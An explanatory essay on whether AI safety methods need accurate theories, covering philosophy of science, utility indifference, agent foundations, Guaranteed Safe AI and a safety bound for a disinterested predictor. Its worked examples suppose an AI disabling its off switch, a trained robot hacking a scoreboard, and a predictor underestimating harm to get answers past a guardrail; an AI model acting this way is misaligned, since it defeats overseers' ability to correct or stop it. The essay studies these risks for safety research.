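# Whether AI safety methods must rest on true theories or may use them as inspiration

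## Theories, methods and what it means for one to rest on the other

AI safety research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people want and to keep them under human control. Many of its methods draw on formal theories from other fields, such as decision theory, which concerns what an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. The agents in these theories are far simpler and more consistent than any person or neural network, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that a safety method works only if the theory behind it is accurate. Others think a false or simplified theory can still suggest a good design, which researchers must then justify in other ways. Some critics think borrowed theories mostly mislead designers.

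An AI system that pursues a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't finish the task once it is off. One remedy, called utility indifference, is to change the system's goals so that being off scores exactly as well as carrying on. The system should then have no reason to resist. But this reasoning treats the system as a maximiser, which assigns a value to every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected value. If the system is really a large neural network with many learned habits, and one of those habits is to protect itself, equal scores may change nothing. Would the remedy then have failed because the theory was false, or was the theory only ever a way of arriving at an idea worth testing?

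### Scientific realism and instrumentalism

Philosophers of science have argued about a general form of this question for well over a century. Scientific realism is the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. "Observe" here means to perceive with the unaided senses, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* counts planets as observable and protons as unobservable. Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools, to be judged by their usefulness rather than their truth. (The "instrumental goals" of AI agents are unrelated.) Older instrumentalists also denied that words for unobservable things mean anything by themselves, so "electron" might be shorthand for a streak in a cloud chamber. Few people now defend that account of meaning, but the broader attitude survives.

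Hilary Putnam made the best-known argument for realism in 1975, when he wrote that it is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. Physical theories predict measurements with great accuracy and let people manipulate processes they cannot see. If the theories were far from the truth, this success would be an implausible coincidence. Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of realism, replied that theories go through a selection process, as organisms do. Scientists drop the theories that fail, so it is unsurprising that the survivors succeed. This explains why the theories in use are successful but not why a particular theory works, which may well be because of what it gets right.

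Other critics see a statistical error in Putnam's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a medical test. The test detects every case of a disease but also wrongly flags one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, a thousand tests will produce about a hundred false positives and one true positive, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Likewise, a theory's success is weak evidence that it is true if true theories are rare among the candidates, and nobody knows how rare they are.

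Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) points to theories that worked well in their day although their central objects do not exist, such as the phlogiston theory and the ether theories of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century physics. Laudan reckoned that for every highly successful theory whose objects are real, one could find half a dozen of these. The pessimistic induction is the inference from such cases that the central objects of today's theories will also turn out not to exist. Laudan also argued that a theory can be right about what exists and still fail. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms because the atomic theory did so badly, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents fared poorly for some thirty years, until geologists had heavily modified it.

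The induction is weak as a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions where the six-to-one ratio comes from and how theories are to be counted. It also objects that the induction makes new evidence irrelevant, as though modern medicine had no better support than the theory of the four humours. Laudan's cases are stronger as counterexamples, because a few successful but false theories are enough to show that a theory can succeed for reasons other than being true.

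Realists have mostly responded by crediting only the parts of a theory that produced its successes, and they argue that these parts tend to survive. Henri Poincaré's example was Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light. Fresnel thought of light as a vibration in the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light kept the equations, and physicists eventually dropped the ether. This response helps anyone who borrows a theory, because they can ask which part produced its successes and whether that part is right, instead of whether the whole theory is true. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that realists identify these parts with hindsight, by checking which ones present-day science has kept. A designer of safety methods has to identify them before knowing which ones later science will keep.

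Van Fraassen's own position, constructive empiricism, is less demanding than realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, it holds that science aims only at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning correct about everything observable. A scientist who accepts a theory believes it is empirically adequate and commits herself to working within it, but she need not believe its claims about what can't be observed. Unlike the older instrumentalists, van Fraassen reads theories literally. He takes a theory of electrons to be about electrons and to be either true or false, but he holds that science can achieve its aim without settling which. A survey by James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén suggests that working scientists' attitudes are largely in line with this view.

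Empirical adequacy is still a demanding standard. It covers all actual observable events, including future ones and ones that nobody records, so a theory that has fitted every observation to date may lack it. Gideon Rosen pointed out that we cannot tell from the evidence in hand whether a theory fits everything observable or only everything observed so far. The difference is crucial for a safety method, because the failures people worry about most are in situations that nobody has tried.

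### Useful falsehoods

Many good theories contain assumptions that their users know to be false. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as intentionally introducing distortion into a theory. Frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents are both idealisations.

Economists rely heavily on the rational agent, and Milton Friedman wrote the classic defence of the practice in 1953. In a passage that Evonomics reprints, he gives the example of an expert billiard player who shoots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths and could solve them instantly. Nobody believes the player does this, but the hypothesis is credible because a player who could not reach much the same result by some means would not be an expert. Elsewhere in *Essays in Positive Economics*, Friedman claimed that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions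 tend to be, since a good theory leaves out whatever makes no difference to its predictions.

The billiards example depends on the player's record of expert play on ordinary tables, and the "as if" claim is safe about as far as that record extends. On a warped table, the formulas might stop predicting his shots. Whether they did would depend on what was going on in his head, which Friedman thought an economist could ignore.

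Nancy Cartwright took the argument into physics in her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, which argued that fundamental laws describe highly idealised objects in models and do not describe reality. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Nature, the Artful Modeler* quotes the book's central claim, that the laws are false as statements of fact and lose their power to explain when they are amended to be true. One of the book's essays, *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, attacks the assumption that these laws describe reality, an assumption she thinks is so entrenched that it has no name.

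Catherine Elgin takes a more positive view of the same facts. In *True Enough* (2017), she calls devices such as the ideal gas model "felicitous falsehoods" and insists that they are part of scientific understanding, not just handy heuristics. No real gas is ideal, but the model highlights features that real gases have and leaves out complications that make no difference to the inquiry. Elgin still thinks that a theory needs some tether to the phenomena, but that the tether need not be truth.

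The ideal gas also shows that a false assumption can lead to an approximately true law. The gas law assumes that molecules are points which exert no force on one another, yet it is approximately true of many real gases. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik holds that the law has to be near the truth but the assumption does not. She also argues that falsity can help. Biologists who explain cooperation with game theory ignore genetics and assume that traits spread in proportion to their success. This allows them to see a pattern, shared by bacteria and governments, that the genetic detail would obscure. Michael Strevens, on the other side of that debate, holds that an idealisation is justified by showing which factors make no difference.

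All of these authors need some way to tell that an omitted factor makes no difference. The textbook check is to de-idealise, which means putting the factor back and seeing whether the result still holds. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think philosophers have made this check unrealistically strict, and they use cases from physics to argue that looser comparisons with more realistic theories can also justify an idealisation. Both approaches require a more realistic theory to compare with. Physicists often have one, while researchers who model an AI system as a rational agent mostly do not, though they can observe how the system behaves.

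### The borrowed frameworks

The theory behind the off-switch remedy is expected utility theory. On this theory a rational agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $u(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Suppose a woman can have £40 for certain, or toss a coin and win £100 on heads and nothing on tails. If her utility is the number of pounds, the certain £40 is worth 40 and the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so she should toss. If instead each extra pound matters less to her than the one before, and her utility is the square root of the number of pounds, the £40 is worth about 6.3 and the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she should take the £40. The theory constrains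 only how her preferences and probabilities combine, not what she may care about.

An off switch also presents a machine with a gamble. Suppose a machine gets a utility of 10 for finishing its task and 0 for being off, and there is a 30 per cent chance that its operators will press the switch. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Disabling the switch guarantees that it finishes the task but takes effort that lowers its utility by, say, 1, leaving 9, so the machine disables the switch. Utility indifference changes only the utility of being off, raising it to 10. Leaving the switch alone then yields 10 and disabling it still yields 9, so the machine leaves it alone. The arithmetic is correct, but whether it applies to a real machine depends on whether the machine chooses in the way the formula describes.

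Engineers do not usually write a utility function into a modern AI system. They use a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores to adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions. The claim that the policy aims at whatever the reward function scores is a further theory, and it may be wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot's trainers gave it a point for every piece of litter it put in a bin. The robot may now pursue points or clean floors, or it may pursue nothing and simply have a habit of moving towards litter. Nobody could tell these policies apart in the room where the robot trained, but they would lead to quite different behaviour in a room with a scoreboard it could hack.

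AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is the rational agent in its purest form. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use it to show what such models leave out. AIXI starts with every computable environment it could be in and gives simpler ones more weight, so that an environment whose program is $\ell$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell}$. It rules out environments that conflict with what it has seen, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer could run it, and it stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is a small part of the world it acts on and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it.

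Even the formula above can fail when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. An agent that can reason about its own workings may learn that it will not take action $a$, and it then assigns $a$ a probability of zero. Since $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of $o$ and $a$ together divided by the probability of $a$, it becomes 0/0, which is undefined. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent then can't calculate what taking that action would have been worth.

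Agent foundations research, also called highly reliable agent design, aims to make AI safe by finding a mathematics of agents and reasoning without this kind of defect. It developed mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The topics listed in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) include decision theory, how an agent can model a world bigger than itself, and logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has not yet worked out. Another is robust delegation, the problem of building a more capable successor that respects one's goals, which covers the off switch. The list also includes subsystem alignment, which means keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole.

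How good the resulting theory would have to be depends on whether researchers use it to build or to predict, a distinction Rice and Manheim develop from Demski. To build a safe agent from the ground up, researchers need a theory that fits at least one advanced system, and they can design the system to suit the theory. Predicting how AI systems in general will behave is much harder, because the theory must fit all of them, including opaque neural networks that other people trained by other methods.

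### What "true" means for a theory of choice

Friedman was explaining how billiard players actually play. He limited this kind of economics to "what is" and excluded "what ought to be", borrowing a phrase from John Neville Keynes. People use expected utility theory both to describe how people choose and to recommend how they should choose, and what it would mean for the theory to be true depends on which use they intend.

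Used as a description, utility theory is the claim that a person or machine chooses as if maximising some utility function. Observation can refute this. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea is a counterexample, because no utility function produces such a ranking. Used as a norm, the theory is a claim about how agents should choose. The man's preferences don't refute it, because if the norm is right, he is making a mistake. People argue for or against a norm instead, for instance by pointing out that his circular preferences leave him open to a money pump, a series of trades that he welcomes individually but that together make him poorer. Critics of a norm look for cases where it gives bad advice, and many think they have one in Newcomb's problem, in which somebody has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

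A method can fail if it relies on a theory of how people ought to choose when it needs a theory of how they actually choose. Suppose an AI system learns what people want by watching what they choose. If people are forgetful or impulsive in ways the theory omits, the system will misread what they want, even if the theory is an excellent account of how they ought to choose.

A norm for a designed object can also become a description of it. In *Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial*, Nora Ammann takes up Herbert Simon's idea that fields such as engineering and medicine study what exists with an eye to what should exist. She compares natural scientists to people drawing maps and designers to people drawing blueprints. A norm for rational agents could be such a blueprint. If engineers built a system that satisfied it, the norm would also describe the system. Ammann objects that scientific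 realism cannot guide this kind of work, because it treats a choice between possible designs as the discovery of a fact. She seems right about the choice, but once the system exists, whether it matches the blueprint is a matter of fact. Simon's example of a bridge shows how long a mismatch can stay hidden. Under normal traffic, drivers can treat the bridge as just a smooth, level surface. The properties of its materials begin to matter when somebody overloads it.

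### Premise and guide

A theory is a premise of a safety method when the argument that the method is safe depends on the theory being true. It is a guide when it suggests a design that someone then justifies on other grounds. We can tell which role a theory has by supposing it is false and checking how much of the case for safety remains.

Utility indifference can rest on expected utility theory or only be inspired by it. An engineer who is confident that the machine will leave its switch alone because 10 is more than 9 is using the theory as a premise. A colleague might take from the same calculation only the idea that a system should have no stake in staying on. She trains a neural network with that in mind, then tries hard to provoke it into resisting shutdown. Her evidence comes from these trials, so it would stand even if the network turned out to have no utility function, but she still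 has to show that the trials resemble the situations the system will face in use.

Physicists had a similar dispute around 1900. Ludwig Boltzmann described a school of physicists who used hypotheses about atoms to reach their equations and then discarded the hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that constructing the equations required assumptions about atoms. Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin's work on the jittering of small particles in liquid soon convinced most sceptics that atoms exist. A theory described as "only a guide" can likewise remain a premise long after its users stop mentioning it. In the colleague's case, the theory may have determined which trials she thought of running.

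Whether someone uses a theory as a premise or as a guide does not depend on whether they are a realist or an instrumentalist about it. The first engineer uses the theory as a premise, but he does not have to believe that anything inside the machine resembles a utility function. He needs only the machine's choices to match the theory in every situation it will meet, tested or untested, and this is a claim about behaviour that van Fraassen could accept. Demski and Garrabrant know that AIXI is false of any agent that could exist, but they take inspiration from it because they feel they really understand how it works and want to understand embedded agents equally well. Using a theory as a guide also has risks, since a bad guide leads people to work on the wrong problems, and some critics, including the AI researcher Richard Ngo, think theories of rationality have done this.

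Hardly anyone holds a pure version of any of these positions. Lyons (2025), in *Scientific Realism*, calls realism the default position of many, but realists widely grant that even the best theories are probably false, strictly speaking. Potochnik reports that both camps in the dispute over idealisation agree that false assumptions are valuable and that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds Friedman's famous essay so ambiguous and inconsistent that a reader can draw several positions from it, and he rewrites it as a realist essay.

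Researchers have also defended agent foundations work both as a guide and as a search for a precise theory. Rice and Manheim collected four arguments for the work. The most modest is that it gives some insight into how AI systems could go wrong, which requires only a guide. Another is that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI without deconfusion, which means making muddled concepts clear enough to reason about. Deconfusion need not end in a precise theory. The other two arguments do require one, either to build a safe agent or, most ambitiously, to predict the behavior of any AI system. Rice and Manheim found that supporters had sometimes used more than one of these arguments or left it unclear which one they were making.

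## The case that safety methods need accurate theories

### The rocket comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the case for precise theory in a 2018 dialogue. It takes place in a world whose engineers have built spaceplanes but have no calculus and think the Sun goes round the Earth. Beth, a researcher, worries that if they aim a rocket at the spot in the sky where they see the Moon, it won't end up there. Alfonso, a sceptic, asks why she doesn't help aircraft engineers test fins that would keep a spaceplane stable in high winds. Beth is glad that someone is designing fins, but says a stable rocket can still miss. She argues that people who can't explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun know too little celestial mechanics to land softly on the Moon.

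Beth's colleagues study how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth. They do this because anyone who can't say how to fire one lacks concepts needed for a Moon flight, not because anyone wants a cannonball in orbit. The counterpart in AI safety is MIRI's work on "tiling agents", which studies how an agent could build a successor that shares its goals, with each successor building the next.

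The dialogue explains a view about AI but doesn't show that AI is like rocketry, and the two differ in one respect. Flying to the Moon safely took much the same knowledge as flying there at all, so nobody had a powerful Moon rocket without knowing how to aim it. AI developers, however, have built very capable systems without a theory of agency. This could mean that the theory is unnecessary, or that developers can build powerful systems but don't know how to direct them.

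Critics also suggested that once spaceplanes reached orbit and kept missing the Moon, mathematicians could work out a rough theory of orbital mechanics before the next launch. Defenders replied that basic research can't be scheduled that way. The dispute matters much more for AI than for rockets, because builders can try again after a rocket misses the Moon but might not be able to after building a powerful AI system with the wrong aims.

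Even in rocketry, theory was far from enough. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that people had Newtonian mechanics by the 1930s, but nobody knew how to get a rocket to the Moon. Spacecraft designers later needed new heat-resistant materials and had to stress-test individual components and a whole wing under fairly realistic conditions. So the comparison supports, at most, the claim that an accurate theory is necessary.

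### Which level of theory a risk calls for

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, pictures scientific knowledge as a tower, with fundamental physics at the bottom and chemistry, biology and economics on the floors above. Theories get messier higher up because they describe more particular things. For example, a description of Africa's coastline can't be as simple as a general theory of planets. Scientists use mathematics on every floor, but their models on the upper floors are less exact or contain more quantities that they must measure.

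How fundamental an engineer's theories must be depends on the risk. An aircraft designer needs mechanics and aerodynamics to keep the wings from snapping, chemistry to keep the fuel from exploding, and electromagnetism and some meteorology to protect against lightning, but she doesn't need particle physics for any of these.

Kosoy traces the risk from AI to Goodhart's curse, which is related to the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. Suppose a system scores a thousand equally good plans, with a random error in each score. It will pick the plan with the most inflated score, and with a million plans, the winner's score would probably be even more inflated. If a few plans score well only because the scoring overlooks the harm they do, a wider search is more likely to find one. This problem doesn't depend on the system's hardware or the details of the world it acts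 in. Kosoy concludes that dealing with the risk requires a general theory of rationality and intelligence, which includes AIXI and broad limits on computation. Designers will also need more specific theories, because they work with particular machines and have to align them with people, who are messy.

A problem with a general cause may not need a general theory to solve it. Gravity is at least as general as Goodhart's curse, and people built sound staircases long before Newton. Kosoy notes that people also made cannons before Newtonian mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. But early builders learnt from structures that collapsed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and credits a deeper theory of civil engineering with bringing the rate below 0.4 per cent per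 decade. Better materials and inspection presumably helped as well. Kosoy's argument is strongest for failures that must not happen even once, because trial and error can't replace theory there.

Another doubt is whether intelligence has a simple theory at its foundation. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about $n^3$ steps. Faster methods take about $n^{2.8}$ or $n^{2.4}$ steps, but they are far more complicated. Programs that think may also get more complicated as they get better. Kosoy answers that a theory of intelligence doesn't have to contain the best program. Complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, can show how hard a problem is even when the best way of solving it is complicated. She expects a theory of intelligence to define intelligence and predict how it depends on, for instance, a program's length and running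 time. Such a theory would accurately describe what is possible, but designers would still have a lot to find out about any particular system.

Kosoy described her goal in a comment on *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), a forum post about highly reliable agent design (HRAD) that later became Rice and Manheim's paper. Her Plan A consists of a mathematical definition of alignment, a specific practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm is aligned. She would accept a solid base of theory and evidence, like the one in cryptography, in place of the proof. Cryptographers typically prove that anyone who breaks their scheme could also solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the proof still depends on a premise that rests on experience, but it is a single, clearly stated premise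 that anyone can try to refute.

Kosoy thinks a sane civilisation would not build artificial general intelligence until it could carry out Plan A. In the real world, she would use the best plan that is ready when rival projects become too dangerous to ignore. She has two weaker plans that rely more on analogy and less on proof.

Plan A is for building a safe system. Kosoy considers a theory that could predict the behaviour of any AI system too ambitious. She cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful, and wrote in the same discussion that he is mainly working towards a theory of this general kind. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a method that works on most of the systems people train, but a safety argument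 would have to show that the method works on the system in question.

### Building on top of a theory

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, thinks a theory can support many layers of further work only if its predictions are extremely precise and accurate. People build complicated things in layers, and whoever works on one layer relies on the layer below without thinking about it. A programmer who adds two whole numbers in the language Python can assume she will get their sum. In the language C, she has to remember that a sum too big for its place in memory can overflow and give a wrong answer. Programmers call an abstraction leaky when its users have to keep such exceptions in mind. Large teams can't pass all the caveats around, so a structure with many layers needs layers that hardly leak.

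Suppose each layer in a stack has a 0.95 probability of working as the next layer assumes, independently of the others. Two layers then both hold with probability of about 0.90, and ten layers all hold with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. To raise the figure for ten layers to 0.95, engineers would need each layer to hold with probability of about 0.995. If failures are not independent, the figure for ten layers could be as low as 0.50, when no two layers ever fail together, or as high as 0.95, when all ten always fail together.

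An imprecise theory can still be useful one layer up. Doctors who know that bacteria evolve can work out that overusing antibiotics will make the drugs less effective, and can explain why in terms of evolution. Engineers built search engines on logic gates, even though nobody could explain how a search engine works by talking only about logic gates. riceissa defines a precise theory as one that supports two or more further layers, and an imprecise theory as one that supports at most one.

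Shah does not recommend agent foundations. He doubts that the field will ever produce a theory precise enough to build on, and he thinks at least two steps separate the theory from advanced AI, since it would have to change how people do machine learning, which would then have to produce safe AI. He holds both views with weak confidence. If he is right, researchers would do better to study machine learning systems directly, just as someone studying how an antidepressant works should observe its effects on animals rather than start with a theory of what makes animals fit to survive. He thinks ideas about safety in existing AI systems can be imprecise because nobody has to build much on top of them. His argument therefore supports the demand for accuracy in remote theories, but it also gives a reason to stop looking for them. A supporter of agent foundations has to deny that the theory will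 be imprecise, that it is so remote, or that building in layers requires such precision.

In the same debate, the AI researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that people have built companies on theories of management and governments on theories of liberty, and that some of these did well even though the theories were far from exact. Shah replied that such institutions are only one layer above their theories. Filan also conceded that the institutions aren't reliable enough for anyone who wants the assurance that security engineers look for.

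His better example is the computer. Transistors sometimes fail, so the simple theory of logic gates is slightly false, but computers work because their designers allowed for some failures. For example, suppose engineers replace a component that works with probability 0.95 with three independent copies that vote. The majority is right with probability $0.95^3 + 3 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.05$, or about 0.993. Ten such layers all work with probability about 0.93, compared with 0.60 for ten single components. Filan thinks a mathematical theory with error bars could support further layers in a similar way, but he agrees that each extra layer makes this harder and makes an exact theory at the bottom more desirable.

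Engineers can correct for failing transistors because they know roughly how often transistors fail and that the failures are mostly independent. Shah said he would be surprised if a mathematical theory of embedded agents came with error bounds tight enough to be useful. At the time, theories of why neural networks do well on new data lacked such bounds except in special cases. There is also no obvious way to make three independent copies of a theory of agency and take the majority answer.

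David Manheim, Rice's co-author, argued more generally in the discussion under riceissa's post that adding layers always loses some accuracy, and that a theory is good to build on when people can tell how much they are losing. Physicists use Newton's mechanics where quantum theory would be more accurate, because they understand the size of the error. In his view, economists often do better with rational agents than with more realistic psychology, because they can at least start to estimate how wrong the rational model is, whereas nobody knows how the errors in a psychological model will add up across a market. If Manheim is right, a safety method can rest on a false theory as long as its designers know how false it is. This requirement is weaker than truth but still hard to meet, because someone who models a neural network as a maximiser would need to know how often, and in which situations,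 the network will depart from the model.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks security needs an argument with few assumptions, each of them very likely. With such an argument, an engineer can be very confident that a system is secure without an accurate model of everything that might happen to it. Suppose a safe has a random six-digit code and locks for good after ten wrong guesses. A thief who doesn't know the code has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it, however clever he is. The engineer has to assume only that the code is random and that nobody can reset the count of wrong guesses, so she doesn't need a theory of thieves.

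Those two assumptions are about the safe itself. Shah replied to Demski that the assumptions behind an AI safety argument must likewise be about the system that people actually build. He added that when one's theory is about idealised agents, it is hard even to state such assumptions about a large neural network, let alone be confident in them. He was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans, because they all concern the AI system that somebody eventually builds. By this point the disagreement is more about what a theory must describe accurately than about how accurate it must be.

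### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods, called Guaranteed Safe AI, that would give AI systems something like the safe's guarantee. Each method has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

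One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The system itself can be an opaque neural network, since the proof only concerns its behavior. But if the world model omits some way in which a molecule can cause disease, the system may approve a dangerous sequence even though the proof is mathematically valid, because the proof assumes that the world model is accurate.

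Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much confidence survives. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a proof covers $n$ steps, we should believe that the system will meet its specification with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the chance of error is one in a thousand per step, the chance of making no errors is about 0.90 over a hundred steps and 0.37 over a thousand. The arithmetic is the same as for Shah's layers, with steps over time in place of layers. To keep the chance of making no errors at 0.999 over a thousand steps, the chance of error per step would have to be about one in a million.

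A world model doesn't have to be exact, however, if it errs on the side of caution. It can allow for a whole set of things that people might do, and the verifier can then check that the system is safe whichever of them happens. Suppose the world model for a self-driving car assumes only that pedestrians may move in any direction at up to three metres per second. This is a poor description of how people walk, but the proof holds for every pedestrian who stays within the limit, though not for one who sprints. However, a car that must be safe against everything a pedestrian could do may hardly be able to move. Human behaviour is also particularly difficult to model, and the paper acknowledges that more accurate models of it may be harder to understand.

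Some people object that the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate enough models of the world are possible. This is a good argument that such models can exist, but the proposal needs one that people can trust, and a dangerous system might have a model that no human could read or check. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every strategy for making AI safe rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, and it helps to know what one is assuming, but the assumptions may still be false. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough for the DNA screener, as the paper notes, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody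 can deduce from physical laws alone.

The proposal also includes safeguards in case the world model is wrong. Operators would monitor the running system and compare what happens with the model's predictions. If the two diverged, a simpler backup system would take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Operators could also approve the system for a short period at a time, so that each proof had to cover less time. Monitoring works only if a mistaken model leads to a harmless surprise before it leads to an accident.

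David Dalrymple, known as davidad, later pursued the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, under the name Safeguarded AI. The programme's Technical Area 2 was meant to develop a general-purpose way of producing AI systems with such guarantees. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) gives a budget of £18 million for a single team to lead this area's machine-learning work. ARIA then cancelled Technical Area 2, citing a "strategic pivot" in the call for proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme now concentrates on a broader set of mathematical tools, which ARIA expects to apply first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who compared theories of designed objects to blueprints, directs the programme.

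ARIA presents the pivot as a response to the rapid advance of frontier AI. A refutation of the theory was not the reason. ARIA (2025) explained in November that the programme needed to make a difference sooner and that feedback comes faster in information technology. The pivot also had a precedent, since the American defence research agency DARPA had shown a decade earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. Still, an accurate world model is much easier to get in the new applications, because people designed the software and chips and wrote down what they were supposed to do, which nobody has done for the world economy.

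### A safety bound for a disinterested predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has since worked on a different kind of guarantee. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions with probabilities and has no stake in the effects of its answers, which makes it more like a weather forecaster than an assistant. The paper's theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous version of the system.

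The system, called the Predictor, learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a wide range of causal models of the world and giving more weight to those that best explain a fixed set of data. The data distinguish what someone observed from what someone merely said, so a claim that the Earth is flat is included only as the fact that a certain society made it. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Before an answer is released, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of some specified harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large.

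The obvious worry is a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the places where this lets its answers through. To show that training is unlikely to produce one, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Before training, when the Predictor's settings are random, some fraction of each band is dangerous. Call the largest such fraction $R_{\text{shell}}$. Training moves the Predictor from band to band, and it may also favour some members of a band over others. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which it multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band. Then no band can be more than $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ dangerous at any stage of training, and since the Predictor is always in some band,

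$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If one Predictor in a million is dangerous to begin with, and training multiplies that proportion by at most a hundred, the chance of a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. If training could multiply the proportion by a million, the bound would be 1, so it would give no assurance of safety.

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could slowly harm a hundred users, each over a hundred risky turns of conversation. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns to let this happen. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

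Bengio and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But a lot depends on how correlated the mistakes are. A Predictor that wrongly classified flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie in directions where Predictors vary a lot and the training loss hardly changes.

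The inequality follows in a few lines once one grants that $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists. The difficult assumptions are the ones that make the bound small and make a small bound amount to safety:

| Assumption | What it does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, and produces nothing that had zero probability at the start | The proof uses it directly | An informal argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small; nobody can compute it directly |
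| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band before training | Keeps $R_{\text{shell}}$ small | A structural argument, so far without a proof for any specific scenario |
| Training never favours a Predictor for the effects of its answers | Gives a reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ | A design requirement; outsiders could not easily test the formal version |
| Only the exact posterior has zero training loss | Makes the loss a measure of distance from honest answers | A design requirement |
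| Training gives enough weight to questions about harm | Makes the loss register mistakes that the guardrail would make | A design requirement |
| With the exact posterior, the guardrail would keep the risk of the whole deployment acceptable | Covers answers that are harmless singly and harmful together | Designers must check it or assume it in each case |
| The candidate causal models include a correct one, and the data and starting probabilities are informative and unbiased | Lets the posterior recognise real hazards | Informal arguments; the theorem does not settle it |
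| Designers have specified the right harmful event, and withholding an answer is the safe option | Connects the bound to the harm people care about | A human judgement about each use |

Most of these assumptions concern the Predictor's training, data and guardrail, which Shah asked for, and few come from the theory of rational choice. But the paper specifies some parts of the system only by what they must achieve. For example, it gives no finished algorithm for separating observations from claims, so the assumptions cannot yet be checked against a complete system. By Kosoy's standard, the paper has a formal definition of danger and a conditional proof but still lacks the practical algorithm.

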